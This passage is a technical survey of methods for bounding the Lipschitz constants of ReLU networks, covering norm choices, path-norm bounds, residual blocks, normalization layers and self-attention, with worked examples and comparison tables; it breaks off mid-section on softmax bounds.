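The function ReLU(x + 1/2) − ReLU(x − 1/2) shows the problem. It is 0 throughout [−2, −1] and 1 throughout [1, 2], so its Lipschitz constant on each interval is 0. But it rises by 1 between x = −1 and x = 1, so its Lipschitz constant on the two intervals together is at least 1/2. The union is not convex, and the path between the intervals crosses the steep part of the function. As Luo and colleagues note, the Lipschitz constant of a differentiable function on a convex region equals the largest gradient norm there. So one can divide a convex region into pieces, bound the Jacobian on each piece and take the largest bound, as long as the pieces leave no gaps.

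Many applications need a bound over only part of the input space. If every pixel lies between 0 and 1, a bound over the box of all such images is enough. But a single calculation over the whole box would probably leave most neurons unstable, and dividing the box finely enough to make them stable would take too many pieces. Xu and Sivaranjani recommend global methods for large regions, where local information helps little and takes extra computation. A certificate for one image needs a bound over only a small ball around that image, provided the certified distance does not exceed the ball's radius.

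In a ReLU network with zero biases, multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies every neuron's input by the same number, so no gate changes. Every slope of the network therefore occurs arbitrarily close to the origin. A bound on any ball around the origin thus holds for all inputs, and shrinking the ball cannot reduce the true Lipschitz constant on it. For the identity network, the bound of 1 obtained by splitting [−1, 1] at 0 is therefore global.

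### The cost of an exact answer

A network with u unstable neurons has at most 2^u activation patterns to consider, and for each one a program must check whether some input in the region produces it. The identity network on [−1, 1] has 2k unstable neurons and so 4^k candidate patterns, but nonzero inputs produce only two of them.

LipMIP avoids trying every pattern separately, but its running time still rises steeply with depth. In Shi and colleagues' tests with 32 neurons per layer, it took 7 seconds at depth 2, 16 seconds at depth 3 and 382 seconds at depth 4. At depth 8 it had not finished after 1,000 seconds, and its upper bound by then was 18,938, about 100 times the layer product. Shi and colleagues obtained a bound of 30.3 in a minute with splitting.

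LipMIP also takes longer on larger regions. For the network with 64 neurons per layer, it took 8 seconds at radius 0.01 and 404 seconds at radius 0.05.

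## Which vector norm gives the best bound?

A Lipschitz constant depends on how we measure changes in the input and the output, so the same network can have a different constant in each norm. Most of the bounds so far use Euclidean length. The 1-norm adds up the absolute values of a vector's coordinates, and the ∞-norm takes the largest of them. Dirksen and colleagues consider the ∞-norm especially relevant to images, because people may not notice a small change to every pixel. For a matrix, the 1-norm and the ∞-norm are much easier to compute than the spectral norm, and they allow a tighter bound than the layer product P. Their main drawback is that they give very large bounds for wide layers.

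### Easy and hard operator norms

The 1-norm of a matrix is its largest absolute column sum, and its ∞-norm is its largest absolute row sum. For the matrix with rows (1, −2) and (3, 0), the absolute column sums are 4 and 2, so the 1-norm is 4. Both absolute row sums are 3, so the ∞-norm is 3. The spectral norm is about 3.26.

A program can compute either sum by reading each entry once, whereas the spectral norm needs an iterative method. For a convolution, the program doesn't need to build the matrix. The ∞-norm is the largest sum of absolute weights feeding any one output channel. This formula holds for any padding and stride, as long as at least one position of the kernel lies entirely inside the image.

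We can also use different norms for the input and the output. The p→q norm of a matrix is the largest q-norm its output can have when the input has a p-norm of 1. Luo and colleagues call Lipschitz constants of this kind non-standard in mathematics but useful for certifying robustness. Some of these norms are easy to compute. The 1→q norm is the largest q-norm of any column, and the 2→∞ norm is the largest Euclidean length of any row.

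Computing the ∞→2 norm is NP-hard. The maximum that defines it is reached at an input whose coordinates are all 1 or −1, so computing it means maximizing a convex quadratic function over the corners of a hypercube. The Lipschitz constant of a two-layer network is hard to compute because it involves the same kind of problem. The 2→1 norm is equally hard, because it equals the ∞→2 norm of the transposed matrix. The ∞→1 norm is also NP-hard, because the ∞→1 norm of AᵀA is the square of the ∞→2 norm of A.

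These hard norms can appear in a layer product. ReLU has Lipschitz constant 1 in every p-norm, so we can choose which p-norm to use for the hidden layers. But if we measure the input in the ∞-norm and the hidden layers in the Euclidean norm, the first factor is the ∞→2 norm of W_1. The usual substitute is the spectral norm of W_1 times √n, where n is the number of inputs.

### Converting a bound from one norm to another

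*Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) converts bounds with the chain

‖x‖_∞ ≤ ‖x‖_2 ≤ ‖x‖_1 ≤ n‖x‖_∞.

Also, ‖x‖_2 is at most √n ‖x‖_∞, and ‖x‖_1 is at most √n ‖x‖_2. Let L_1, L_2 and L_∞ be the Lipschitz constants when we use the corresponding norm for both the input and the output. For a network with n inputs and k outputs, these inequalities give the following conversion factors. The last column is for an MNIST classifier with 784 inputs and 10 outputs.

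| Known constant | Wanted constant | Multiply by | MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| L_2 | L_∞ | √n | 28 |
| L_2 | L_1 | √k | 3.2 |
| L_∞ | L_2 | √k | 3.2 |
| L_1 | L_2 | √n | 28 |
| L_∞ | L_1 | k | 10 |
| L_1 | L_∞ | n | 784 |

It is best to convert between norms only once, after bounding the whole network, because converting each layer's norm separately would multiply the bound by a conversion factor for every layer.

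If we have bounds in both the 1-norm and the ∞-norm, we can get a Euclidean bound without any dimension factor. The spectral norm of any matrix is at most the square root of the product of its 1-norm and its ∞-norm. Applying this to the Jacobian at every input gives

L_2 ≤ √(L_1 L_∞).

### Multiplying absolute values first

Pintore and Després found a bound, K3, that improves on P in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm. Let |W| be the matrix whose entries are the absolute values of W's entries. Then

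K3 = ‖ |W_m| |W_(m−1)| ... |W_1| ‖.

The proof that K3 lies between the free-gate maximum K and P starts with the entries of W_m D_(m−1) ... D_1 W_1. Each entry is a sum over the paths from one input to one output, and each path contributes the product of its weights and gates. The gates lie between 0 and 1, so the entry's absolute value is at most the sum of the absolute weight products, which is the corresponding entry of |W_m| ... |W_1|. Increasing the absolute values of a matrix's entries cannot reduce its absolute row or column sums, so K ≤ K3.

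The other inequality, K3 ≤ P, holds in the 1-norm and the ∞-norm because the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, and in these two norms |W| has the same norm as W.

This last step fails for the spectral norm. The matrix with rows (1, 1) and (−1, 1) has spectral norm √2, but its matrix of absolute values has spectral norm 2. If two layers both use this matrix, P is 2, but the norm of the product of the absolute-value matrices is 4, which is still a valid bound but a looser one.

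In the ∞-norm, K3 is the largest Lipschitz bound among the network's outputs, where each neuron's bound is calculated from the bounds of the neurons that feed it. Every input has a bound of 1. Each later neuron's bound is the sum of the bounds of the neurons that feed it, each multiplied by the absolute value of the connecting weight. This takes about as much work as running the network once. For the 1-norm, the calculation runs backwards from the outputs.

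On the alternating network, K3 gives the exact constant, 1, at every even depth, because the matrices have no negative entries and cancel in pairs. On the identity network with k copies, K3 is 2^k, the same as P, and cannot be lower because K is also 2^k.

### Adding the averaged-operator expansion

K3 ignores any cancellation between positive and negative paths. Pintore and Després recover some of it by using the expansion behind the Combettes-Pesquet bound, which writes each gate matrix as ½(I + Z). For two layers, their combined bound is

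K4 = ½ ( ‖W_2 W_1‖ + ‖ |W_2| |W_1| ‖ ).

With more layers, K4 averages over all the ways of cutting the chain into blocks. For each way, we multiply the matrices within every block, take the absolute value of each entry in the results, multiply those results together and then take the norm. K4 is at least K and never larger than either K3 or the Combettes-Pesquet bound.

For a two-layer network with one input and one output, K4 equals K. Suppose the positive paths add up to p and the negative ones to −q. The best choice of free gates keeps only the positive paths or only the negative ones, so K is the larger of p and q. K4 is (|p − q| + p + q)/2, which also equals the larger of p and q.

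Written this way, K4 has as many terms as the Combettes-Pesquet bound. A similar recursion avoids computing them all by averaging the matrices before taking the norm. Let E_1 = |W_1| and

E_k = |W_k ... W_1| / 2^(k−1) + Σ |W_k ... W_(i+1)| E_i / 2^(k−i),

where the sum runs over i from 1 to k − 1. The norm of E_m is still at least K, because every entry of E_m is at least the size of the corresponding entry of any free-gate product. It is at most K4, because the norm of an average is at most the average of the norms.

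### The network for x²

Pintore and Després also computed K3 and K4 for the x² network described earlier. Its tent function is

g(x) = 1 − ReLU(2x − 1) − ReLU(1 − 2x),

and the network computes x − g(x)/4 − g(g(x))/16 and so on, with one more term for each hidden layer. Each hidden layer has two neurons for the tent and a third that carries the running total.

In the table, K1 is the Combettes-Pesquet bound and K2 is their version of SeqLip.

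| Hidden layers | P | K1 | K2 | K3 | K4 | True constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.53 | 3.65 | 3 | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| 4 | 129 | 14.4 | 12.5 | 5 | 1.9375 | 1.9375 |
| 6 | 2,049 | 66.0 | 49.2 | 7 | 1.984 | 1.984 |

The values of P in the original table match the ∞-norm, although the table doesn't specify a norm. With one hidden layer, the matrices are the column (2, −2, 1) and the row (1/4, 1/4, 1). The product of their norms is 3 in the ∞-norm, 5 in the 1-norm and 3.18 in the Euclidean norm. The true constant, K3 and K4 each have the same value in the 1-norm as in the ∞-norm, because the network has only one input and one output. The paper gives the constant for four hidden layers as 1.93875, but the correct value is 2 − 1/16 = 1.9375.

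P grows by a factor of about 4 per layer because each tent neuron after the first hidden layer has two incoming weights of size 2. But the output multiplies the sixth tent by only 1/4^6. K3 includes this small weight, so each extra layer adds 1 to K3. K4 also accounts for the opposite slopes of the two tent neurons. Their paths cancel if both gates are open, so the slope is largest when only one gate is open.

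The result depends on how one writes the tent function. Between 0 and 1, it also equals ReLU(2x) − ReLU(4x − 2). With this version, K4 grows linearly with depth and all the other bounds grow exponentially.

Pintore and Després also built a network that approximates the product xy for x and y between −1 and 1. The function xy has Lipschitz constant 2 in the ∞-norm on this square, but every bound they computed for the network, including K4, grew exponentially with depth. They tried two versions, one with hidden layers alternating between 33 and 15 neurons and one alternating between 42 and 15. The wider version had smaller bounds, which they attribute to its more symmetric construction.

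### Random networks and digit classifiers

In Pintore and Després's ∞-norm test on random three-layer networks, described earlier, K3 averaged 0.546 times P and K4 averaged 0.288 times P. K4 was the tightest of the four bounds on average, slightly tighter than SeqLip, but it was still about twice K.

P was much looser in the ∞-norm than in the Euclidean norm. In Combettes and Pesquet's Euclidean test of networks of the same size, P was only about 2.2 times K, about as tight as K4 was in the ∞-norm.

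For the three MNIST classifiers described earlier, Pintore and Després computed the bounds in both norms. These are the values without weight regularization.

| Network and norm | P | Combettes-Pesquet | K3 | K4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 1-norm | 2,172 | 406 | 802 | 235 |
| B, 1-norm | 8,916 | 1,759 | 3,190 | 995 |
| C, 1-norm | 13,480 | 2,488 | 3,790 | 1,216 |
| A, ∞-norm | 76,020 | 12,680 | 33,640 | 8,197 |
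| B, ∞-norm | 392,500 | 64,210 | 128,600 | 33,280 |
| C, ∞-norm | 638,800 | 100,700 | 160,200 | 38,320 |

K4 was 9 to 17 times smaller than P. The Combettes-Pesquet bound was tighter than K3 on all three networks, but strong regularization reversed that order for network C in the 1-norm, where K4 was 123, K3 was 185, and the Combettes-Pesquet bound was 234.

The 1-norm bounds are smaller, but that does not make them better certificates. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 is a change of 0.01 in the ∞-norm but 7.84 in the 1-norm. To apply network A's 1-norm bound to changes measured in the ∞-norm, we must multiply 235 by 784, which gives about 184,000. Computing K4 directly in the ∞-norm gives a tighter bound of 8,197.

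For changes measured in the Euclidean norm, the square root of the product of network A's two K4 values gives a bound of about 1,390. Converting the 1-norm bound alone would give about 6,600, and converting the ∞-norm bound alone about 25,900.

The max-pooling decomposition discussed earlier makes the ∞-norm values larger than they need to be. When we calculate K3 neuron by neuron, we can instead give a max-pooling neuron the largest bound among its inputs. For network B, this gives a K3 of at most 24,500, which is already tighter than the table's K4.

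### Rescaling neurons

Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by a positive number c multiplies its output by c. If we also divide its outgoing weights by c, the network computes the same function as before. In *Path-SGD*, Neyshabur, Salakhutdinov and Srebro (2015) used this fact to design a training method whose steps do not depend on the scaling.

P depends on the scaling. As shown earlier, a suitable scaling turns both matrices of the two-layer alternating network into the identity, which reduces P from 4 to 1. Scaling can also make P as large as we like. The matrices diag(c, 1/c) and diag(1/c, c) give the same function for every positive c, but P is c² when c is at least 1.

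Rescaling the neurons has the same effect on P as using a weighted norm for the hidden layer, in which some coordinates count more than others. For the ∞-norm, the best scaling comes from going through the hidden layers in order and rescaling each neuron so that its absolute incoming weights add up to 1. Every matrix except the last then has norm 1, and the last has norm K3, so P equals K3. No scaling can do better, because P is never smaller than K3, and rescaling doesn't change the product of the weights along any path, so K3 stays the same. For the x² network with six hidden layers, rescaling would reduce P from 2,049 to 7.

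K4 doesn't change under rescaling either. Neither does LipSDP, the semidefinite bound with one multiplier per neuron, because its multipliers can absorb the scaling. The Combettes-Pesquet bound can change. In the Euclidean norm, finding the best scaling for two layers is a semidefinite program.

K3 is an example of a path norm, which combines the products of weights along all paths through a network. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2023) extended path norms to ReLU networks with pooling, skip connections and several outputs. Its results also give an upper bound for the hard ∞→1 case. If no input changes by more than 1, the total change in the outputs is at most the sum of the absolute weight products over all paths.

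A later path-norm result, from *A rescaling-invariant Lipschitz bound based on path-metrics for modern ReLU network parameterizations* (Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues, 2024), bounds how much the output changes when the weights change and the input stays fixed. The bound is useful for pruning and for rounding weights, but it does not limit the effect of an adversarial change to the input.

### Treating two ReLUs as one activation

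None of these bounds can fall below K, so they all give at least 2^k on the identity network with k copies. We can get a tighter bound by treating each pair of neurons as a single CReLU activation, which maps x to (ReLU(x), ReLU(−x)).

In the 1-norm, CReLU preserves the distance between any two numbers. If the numbers have the same sign, only one output changes, by the full distance. If they have opposite signs, both outputs change, and the changes add up to the distance. The next layer, the row (1, −1), has induced 1-norm 1, so the product for any number of copies k is 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant. The product is 2^(k/2) in the Euclidean norm and 2^k in the ∞-norm.

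*Incremental stability in p=1 and p=∞* (2026) uses activations like this to build networks with tight Lipschitz bounds. It recommends the absolute value for any p-norm and CReLU for any except the ∞-norm.

### Wide layers

K3 and K4 did well on networks with few neurons or small convolutions, but they do worse as layers get wider. With He initialization, the absolute weights entering a neuron in a layer of width n add up to about 2√(n/π). For a width of 1,000 that is about 36, so K3 grows by a factor of about 36 per layer, whereas the spectral norm is about 2.83 at any large width.

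For ten layers of 1,000 neurons with 1,000 inputs, K3 is about 3 × 10^15 in the ∞-norm, and K4 is at least K3/2^9, or about 6 × 10^12. The Euclidean layer product is 32,768, and multiplying it by √1,000 gives an ∞-norm bound of about 10^6. This bound is millions of times tighter than K4, even though it uses the plain layer product and includes the dimension factor √1,000.

Gonon and colleagues also measured very large path norms. For ResNet18, the sum over all paths was 1.3 × 10^30, and for the deeper ResNets it was too large for 32-bit arithmetic. The ResNet18 figure bounds the total change over 1,000 outputs, so the bound for the most sensitive output is still at least 10^27. Pruning lowers the path norm because each weight set to zero eliminates every path through it. After 19 rounds of pruning, the path norm of ResNet18 had fallen to about 10^17.

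### The true constant in different norms

The true Lipschitz constant also depends on the norm. Dirksen and colleagues determined it, up to a fixed factor, for very wide random ReLU networks with zero biases and one output. With d inputs and H hidden layers, it is of order

- √(d ln(eH)) for p-norms with p below 2;
- d^(1−1/p) √(ln(eH)) for p of 2 or more, which is d √(ln(eH)) in the ∞-norm.

For a network with one output, the Lipschitz constant in the ∞-norm is the largest 1-norm of the gradient over all inputs. At a typical input, the gradient's d coordinates behave like independent standard Gaussians, so their absolute values add up to about 0.8d. The gradient's 1-norm at the worst input is therefore larger than at a typical input by at most a factor of order √(ln(eH)).

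In the 1-norm, the Lipschitz constant is the largest coordinate of the gradient over all inputs. At a typical input, the largest coordinate is of order √(ln d), but the theorem shows that it reaches at least order √d at some input. Measuring gradients at a few random inputs would therefore greatly underestimate the constant.

Dirksen and colleagues show that adding biases to a ReLU network never lowers its Lipschitz constant. Their upper bound for symmetric biases, given earlier for the Euclidean norm, depends on d in the same way as the zero-bias constant in every p-norm, up to logarithmic factors.

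For the wide zero-bias networks, multiplying the Euclidean Lipschitz constant L_2 by √d gives the ∞-norm constant L_∞ to within a fixed factor. The reverse conversion is less accurate. With one output, L_∞ is itself an upper bound on L_2, but it is too large by a factor of order √d.

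## How do skip connections and normalization layers enter the bound?

Besides weight matrices and activations, most deep networks have skip connections, which add a layer's input to the output of a later layer, and normalization layers, which rescale their inputs. A skip connection turns part of the layer product into a sum. A normalization layer contributes another factor to the product, which can be far below 1 or in the hundreds. The bounds below use Euclidean length unless another norm is named.

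### Residual blocks

A residual block computes x + g(x), where the branch g usually contains two or three weight layers. If g has Lipschitz constant c, the triangle inequality gives

‖x + g(x) − y − g(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ + ‖g(x) − g(y)‖ ≤ (1 + c) ‖x − y‖,

so the block's constant is at most 1 + c. Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, derive this rule and bound c by the product of the constants inside the branch. The bounds for successive blocks multiply, as they do for layers.

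If every residual branch has Lipschitz constant c, the bound for 50 blocks is (1 + c)^50. This is about 2.7 for c = 0.02, 117 for c = 0.1, and 10^15 for c = 1.

For a residual block x + g(x) whose branch g has Lipschitz constant c, the looseness of the bound 1 + c depends on the direction in which the branch's output changes relative to the input. If g(x) = cx, the block stretches every change by exactly 1 + c. If g(x) = −cx with c = 0.1, each block shrinks every change by 10%, leaving 0.5% of its length after 50 blocks. If the branch's response is c times as long as the input change and perpendicular to it, the length grows by a factor of √(1 + c²) per block. Over 50 blocks, that is a factor of 1.28 for c = 0.1 and 3.4 × 10^7 for c = 1. Random directions in a wide layer are nearly perpendicular, so misalignment can make the bound 1 + c loose, just as it can for the product of layer norms.

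### Sums over paths

For networks that branch and rejoin in other ways, Luo and colleagues use the sum over paths described earlier. In a chain of 50 residual blocks, a path takes either the skip connection or the branch at each block, so there are 2^50 paths. If c = 1, every path contributes 1, so the bound is 2^50. If c = 0.1, a path through j branches contributes 0.1^j, and paths through at most seven branches contribute 108 of the total 117.

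A program can compute this sum without listing the paths, because every path passes through the addition at the end of each block. The sum for the whole network is therefore the sum up to that addition times the sum after it. Splitting at every addition reduces the sum of 10^15 products to (1 + c)^50, a product of 50 two-term sums.

Luo and colleagues state this rule for any network that splits into two pieces when a single node is removed. They describe the resulting bound as significantly tighter than the sum over all paths. But if each piece is also bounded by a sum over its paths, the two bounds are equal, because multiplying the sums for the pieces gives the sum over all paths. Splitting the network tightens the bound only when a bound better than the path sum is available for at least one piece.

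Some networks have no such junctions, for example those in which every layer feeds every later layer. For these networks, a program can go through the nodes in order and store one number for each, as AutoLip does.

### A residual block with constant 1

A better bound is available for a block that Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*:

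x − (2/‖W‖²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b).

The two matrices in the branch each contribute a factor of ‖W‖, so the bound on the branch's constant is 2 and the simple rule gives a bound of 3 for the block. The block's actual constant is at most 1.

To prove this, write the block's Jacobian as

I − (2/‖W‖²) WᵀDW,

where D is the gate matrix. For any vector v, the number vᵀWᵀDWv is the sum of the squared entries of Wv over the active neurons. It therefore lies between 0 and ‖W‖² ‖v‖². The eigenvalues of the symmetric matrix WᵀDW lie between 0 and ‖W‖², so those of the Jacobian lie between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1. The norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so the Jacobian's norm is at most 1.

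The triangle inequality allows for a branch that reinforces the skip connection, but this branch always opposes it. If W has a single row, the block leaves an input unchanged when the neuron is off and reflects it across a plane when the neuron is on. The bound for 50 such blocks is therefore 1, whereas the triangle inequality gives 3^50, about 7 × 10^23.

Meunier and colleagues derived the block by treating the branch as a gradient descent step on a convex function. Such a step never moves two points further apart if its size is at most 2/L, where L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. Here, L is at most ‖W‖².

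General methods recover only part of the difference. Splitting the ReLU as in the Combettes-Pesquet bound writes the Jacobian as

(I − WᵀW/‖W‖²) − WᵀZW/‖W‖²,

where Z is diagonal with entries between −1 and 1. Each of the two parts has norm at most 1, so this bound is 2.

With all gates closed, the Jacobian is the identity, so the block's free-gate maximum K is exactly 1. The true Lipschitz constant can be lower. For example, if W is the column (1, −1) and b = 0, then ‖W‖² = 2 and the branch subtracts ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), which equals x. The block returns 0 for every input, so its true constant is 0.

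The guarantee depends on an accurate value of ‖W‖. If the computed norm is 1% too low, the step is too large and the block's constant can reach 1.04, which compounds to a bound of about 7.3 over 50 blocks. If the computed norm is too high, the guarantee still holds but the branch contributes less. Meunier and colleagues therefore run one step of power iteration per pass during training and 100 steps for evaluation. They trained networks of up to 1,000 layers without normalization.

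They left open which functions these blocks can represent. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) studies networks that combine the blocks with constrained affine maps. Residual networks of this type can approximate any scalar-valued 1-Lipschitz function, according to *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers* (2026), which uses the same blocks in Transformers.

### Batch normalization

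Batch normalization shifts and rescales each feature separately:

y_i = γ_i (x_i − μ_i)/√(σ_i² + ε) + β_i.

Here γ_i and β_i are learned, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. During training, μ_i and σ_i² are the mean and variance of feature i over the current batch. At inference they are stored averages, so the layer is a fixed affine map with a diagonal matrix. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest |γ_i|/√(σ_i² + ε) over all features. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives this formula, and Gouk and colleagues give it without ε.

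One can include this constant as a separate factor in the product, but it is usually better to merge the layer with the weight matrix W before it. If S is the diagonal matrix of the scaling factors, the merged layer has the matrix SW, and ‖SW‖ is at most ‖S‖ ‖W‖.

The difference can be large because batch normalization tends to undo the scaling in W. Suppose W = diag(10, 1/10) and each input has variance 1. The two outputs then have standard deviations 10 and 1/10. With γ_i = 1 and ε negligible, S = diag(1/10, 10). Multiplying the norms of S and W gives 10 × 10 = 100, but SW is the identity, so the merged factor is 1.

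Merging doesn't change the network's function or its true constant. For a convolution, merging multiplies each output channel's kernel by that channel's factor. The two layers can be merged only if there is no activation between them. In residual blocks that apply normalization, ReLU and convolution in that order, the first normalization layer of each branch follows an addition, so it usually keeps its own factor in the bound.

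*The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks* gives a larger value for the constant because it uses the Euclidean length of the vector of scaling factors instead of the largest factor. This value is still an upper bound, but for 512 equal factors it is about 23 times too large.

The same paper argues that normalization reduces a network's Lipschitz constant exponentially with depth when the variances are large. For a trained ResNet18, it reports a product of weight norms of about 10^50 and a combined factor of about 10^−25 from the 20 batch normalization layers. Multiplying these gives about 10^25, which is not a proven bound because the formula omits the learned scales γ_i and the skip connections.

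The comparison also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Multiplying the weights before a normalization layer by 10 also multiplies the standard deviations by 10, so the network computes almost the same function once the stored averages are updated. But the product of the weight norms is now ten times larger and the normalization factor is a tenth of its earlier value, so neither number means much on its own.

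### Layer normalization

Layer normalization computes the mean and variance from the coordinates of a single input vector, so it never becomes a fixed affine map. For a vector x with n coordinates, mean x̄ and variance v, it returns

γ_i (x_i − x̄)/√(v + ε) + β_i

in coordinate i. Let u be the vector with entries x_i − x̄, and let C be the matrix that subtracts the mean from a vector. The Jacobian, which *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (2020) works out, is

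diag(γ) × (C − uuᵀ/(n(v + ε))) / √(v + ε).

The middle matrix has norm at most 1 because it sends constant vectors to zero, multiplies u by ε/(v + ε) (since ‖u‖² = nv), and leaves vectors perpendicular to both unchanged. The Jacobian's norm is therefore at most max|γ_i|/√(v + ε).

The variance v can be zero, so the global bound is max|γ_i|/√ε, and without ε the layer would have no finite Lipschitz constant. For γ_i = 1 and ε = 10^−5, the bound is about 316. *Power law graph attention* (2026) uses ε = 10^−6, which gives 1,000 for the same γ_i. Both figures are exact for the layer alone, because an input whose coordinates are all equal attains them.

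Most inputs are far from this worst case. *Power law graph attention* also gives a local bound of max|γ_i|/√(v_0 + ε), which holds where the variance is at least v_0. With v_0 = 1 and every γ_i = 1, this bound is just under 1. Using it in a certificate requires a proof that the variance is at least v_0 for every input in the region.

*Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (Ye, Ma and colleagues, 2023) bounds the Lipschitz constant of layer normalization in the ∞-norm by n × max|γ_i|/√ε. Converting the Euclidean bound to the ∞-norm gives a tighter result, because the conversion multiplies it by only √n. For n = 768, ε = 10^−5 and max|γ_i| = 1, the converted bound is about 8,800, compared with 243,000 for the paper's bound.

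The bound for a residual network depends on where the normalization layer is placed. Let c be the Lipschitz constant of the branch without normalization, and let γ_i = 1 and ε = 10^−5. Normalizing after the addition gives a bound of 316(1 + c) per block, which is at least 316 however small the branch's weights are. Normalizing at the start of the branch gives 1 + 316c per block. With c = 0.001 and 24 blocks, the bounds for the whole network are about 10^60 and 730, respectively. Transformers use both arrangements, though their attention layers need separate bounds.

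### Exponential growth of the true constant

The true Lipschitz constant of a normalized network can grow exponentially with depth, so a large bound is not always loose. The theorems in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* concern batch normalization during training, where the statistics come from the current batch. The network's input is then a whole batch, written as a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix and divides each column of the result by its length, with no activation function.

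The main theorem states that, for every width k of at least 2, there are positive constants C and g such that, at every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weight matrices gives the network a Lipschitz constant of at least C e^(gm).

The proof starts from a batch X whose columns all have length 1 but are nearly parallel. As long as the columns are far from perpendicular, multiplying by some orthogonal matrix and then normalizing increases the determinant of XᵀX, which measures how close they are to perpendicular, by at least a fixed factor. After m such layers, the columns point in clearly different directions. The proof then forms a second batch, Y, by setting the smallest singular value of X to zero. The columns of Y are linearly dependent, and no later layer can change that, so the two outputs end up a fixed distance apart. The initial distance between X and Y can be exponentially small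 in m, which makes the ratio of output distance to input distance exponentially large.

A second theorem proves the same growth for the output's sensitivity to the weights, with the input batch fixed and multiples of X and Y in the first weight matrix. The results also hold with mean subtraction, and with ReLUs if the normalization layers add a shift large enough to keep every neuron active.

A simpler example uses normalization that includes ε. Let every weight matrix be the identity, and let one feature be zero for the whole batch. Each layer multiplies a very small change in that feature by 1/√ε and still maps zero to zero, so the next layer does the same. With ε = 10^−5, the true constant after ten layers is 10^25. No layer can stretch a change by more than 1/√ε, so the product of the layers' constants equals the true constant, and both grow exponentially with depth. The network is this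 steep only in a tiny region, because each normalized column has length at most 1.

Without ε, even a single layer has no finite Lipschitz constant over all batches for which it is defined. Reversing the sign of a column of length δ changes the input by 2δ and the output by 2, however small δ is. In the theorem, the two batches need not contain a column close to zero.

These results are compatible with the claim in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, because normalization divides by a standard deviation, which shrinks changes when the variance is large and magnifies them when it is small. The theorems on exponential growth also do not apply to batch normalization with stored averages, which is affine. Layer normalization, however, still computes its statistics from each input at inference. Stacking layer normalizations with identity weights, γ_i = 1, and β_i = 0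 gives the same growth as the simpler example at an input whose coordinates are all equal.

In the paper's experiments with two features, the distance between the constructed batches grew exponentially with depth, as predicted. For random pairs of nearby batches, the median and 95th percentile of the growth stayed almost flat as depth increased. The network is therefore steep at some inputs that are hard to find by random sampling.

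The paper also tested a ResNet56 trained on CIFAR-10 by adding noise to the images. Noise that changed only an image's singular values did much less damage than independent noise of equal energy on pixels, rows or columns. The paper proposes that independent noise adds new singular directions, which normalization then magnifies. The experiment is weaker evidence for the theorem's mechanism because it concerns the rank of an image, while the theorem concerns the rank of a batch. If the network used stored averages, as is usual at inference, its normalization layers were also fixed scalings. Repeating the test on networks without normalization would show whether normalization causes the difference.

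## Can attention layers be bounded?

Attention lets a transformer combine information from different parts of its input. It has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs, so we can include it in the layer product only if we restrict the inputs to a ball or change how attention computes its weights. Either approach gives a valid bound for one layer, but multiplying these bounds across a deep transformer can give a bound as large as 10^264.

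### Dot-product self-attention

A transformer represents its input as a sequence of n vectors called tokens, each standing for a piece of text or a patch of an image. Self-attention replaces every token with a weighted average computed from the whole sequence. Three learned matrices turn each token x_i into a query W_Q x_i, a key W_K x_i and a value W_V x_i. The score that token i gives to token j is the dot product of i's query and j's key, divided by √k, where k is the number of coordinates in a query:

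s_ij = x_iᵀ A x_j, with A = W_Qᵀ W_K / √k.

The softmax function turns token i's scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

p_ij = e^(s_ij) / (e^(s_i1) + ... + e^(s_in)).

The i-th output is the average of the values with these weights, p_i1 W_V x_1 + ... + p_in W_V x_n. Most transformers run several such "heads" in parallel, multiply each head's output by another matrix, and add the results, so bounds for the individual heads give a bound for the whole layer by the triangle inequality.

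### Why there is no global constant

Suppose the tokens are single numbers, the query, key and value matrices all equal 1, and the sequence is (0, 10). The first token gives both tokens a score of 0, so its weights are 1/2 and 1/2 and its output is 5. If we move the first token from 0 to 0.1, its scores become 0.01 and 1, its weights become 0.27 and 0.73, and its output rises to 7.32. The output has changed 23 times as much as the input.

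For the sequence (0, s), the slope of the first output with respect to the first token is s²/4 + 1/2, which grows without limit as s increases. One factor of s in s²/4 comes from the second token's score, which is the product of the two tokens and so changes s times as fast as the first token. The other comes from averaging two values that are s apart, since shifting weight between them moves the average in proportion to s.

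*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* proves that dot-product self-attention has no finite Lipschitz constant, for any number of heads and every p-norm, as long as the weight matrices are not zero. When a token is zero, the derivative of the output at its position with respect to that token includes the variance of all the tokens, which can be arbitrarily large. Adding biases to the queries and keys doesn't make the constant finite.

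### What the softmax contributes

The softmax has a Lipschitz constant of 1/2, so it is not the obstacle to bounding an attention layer. Its Jacobian at weights p is M(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ. For any vector u, the number uᵀM(p)u is the variance of u's entries when entry j has probability p_j. A variance is at most a quarter of the squared range, and the squared range of a unit vector's entries is at most 2, so the norm of M(p) is at most 1/2. It equals 1/2 when two tokens each have weight 1/2. Luo and colleagues also give 1/2, correcting an earlier published value of 1.

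Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, give a sharper bound that depends on the two largest weights, p_1 and p_2:

‖M(p)‖ ≤ p_1 (1 − p_1 + p_2).

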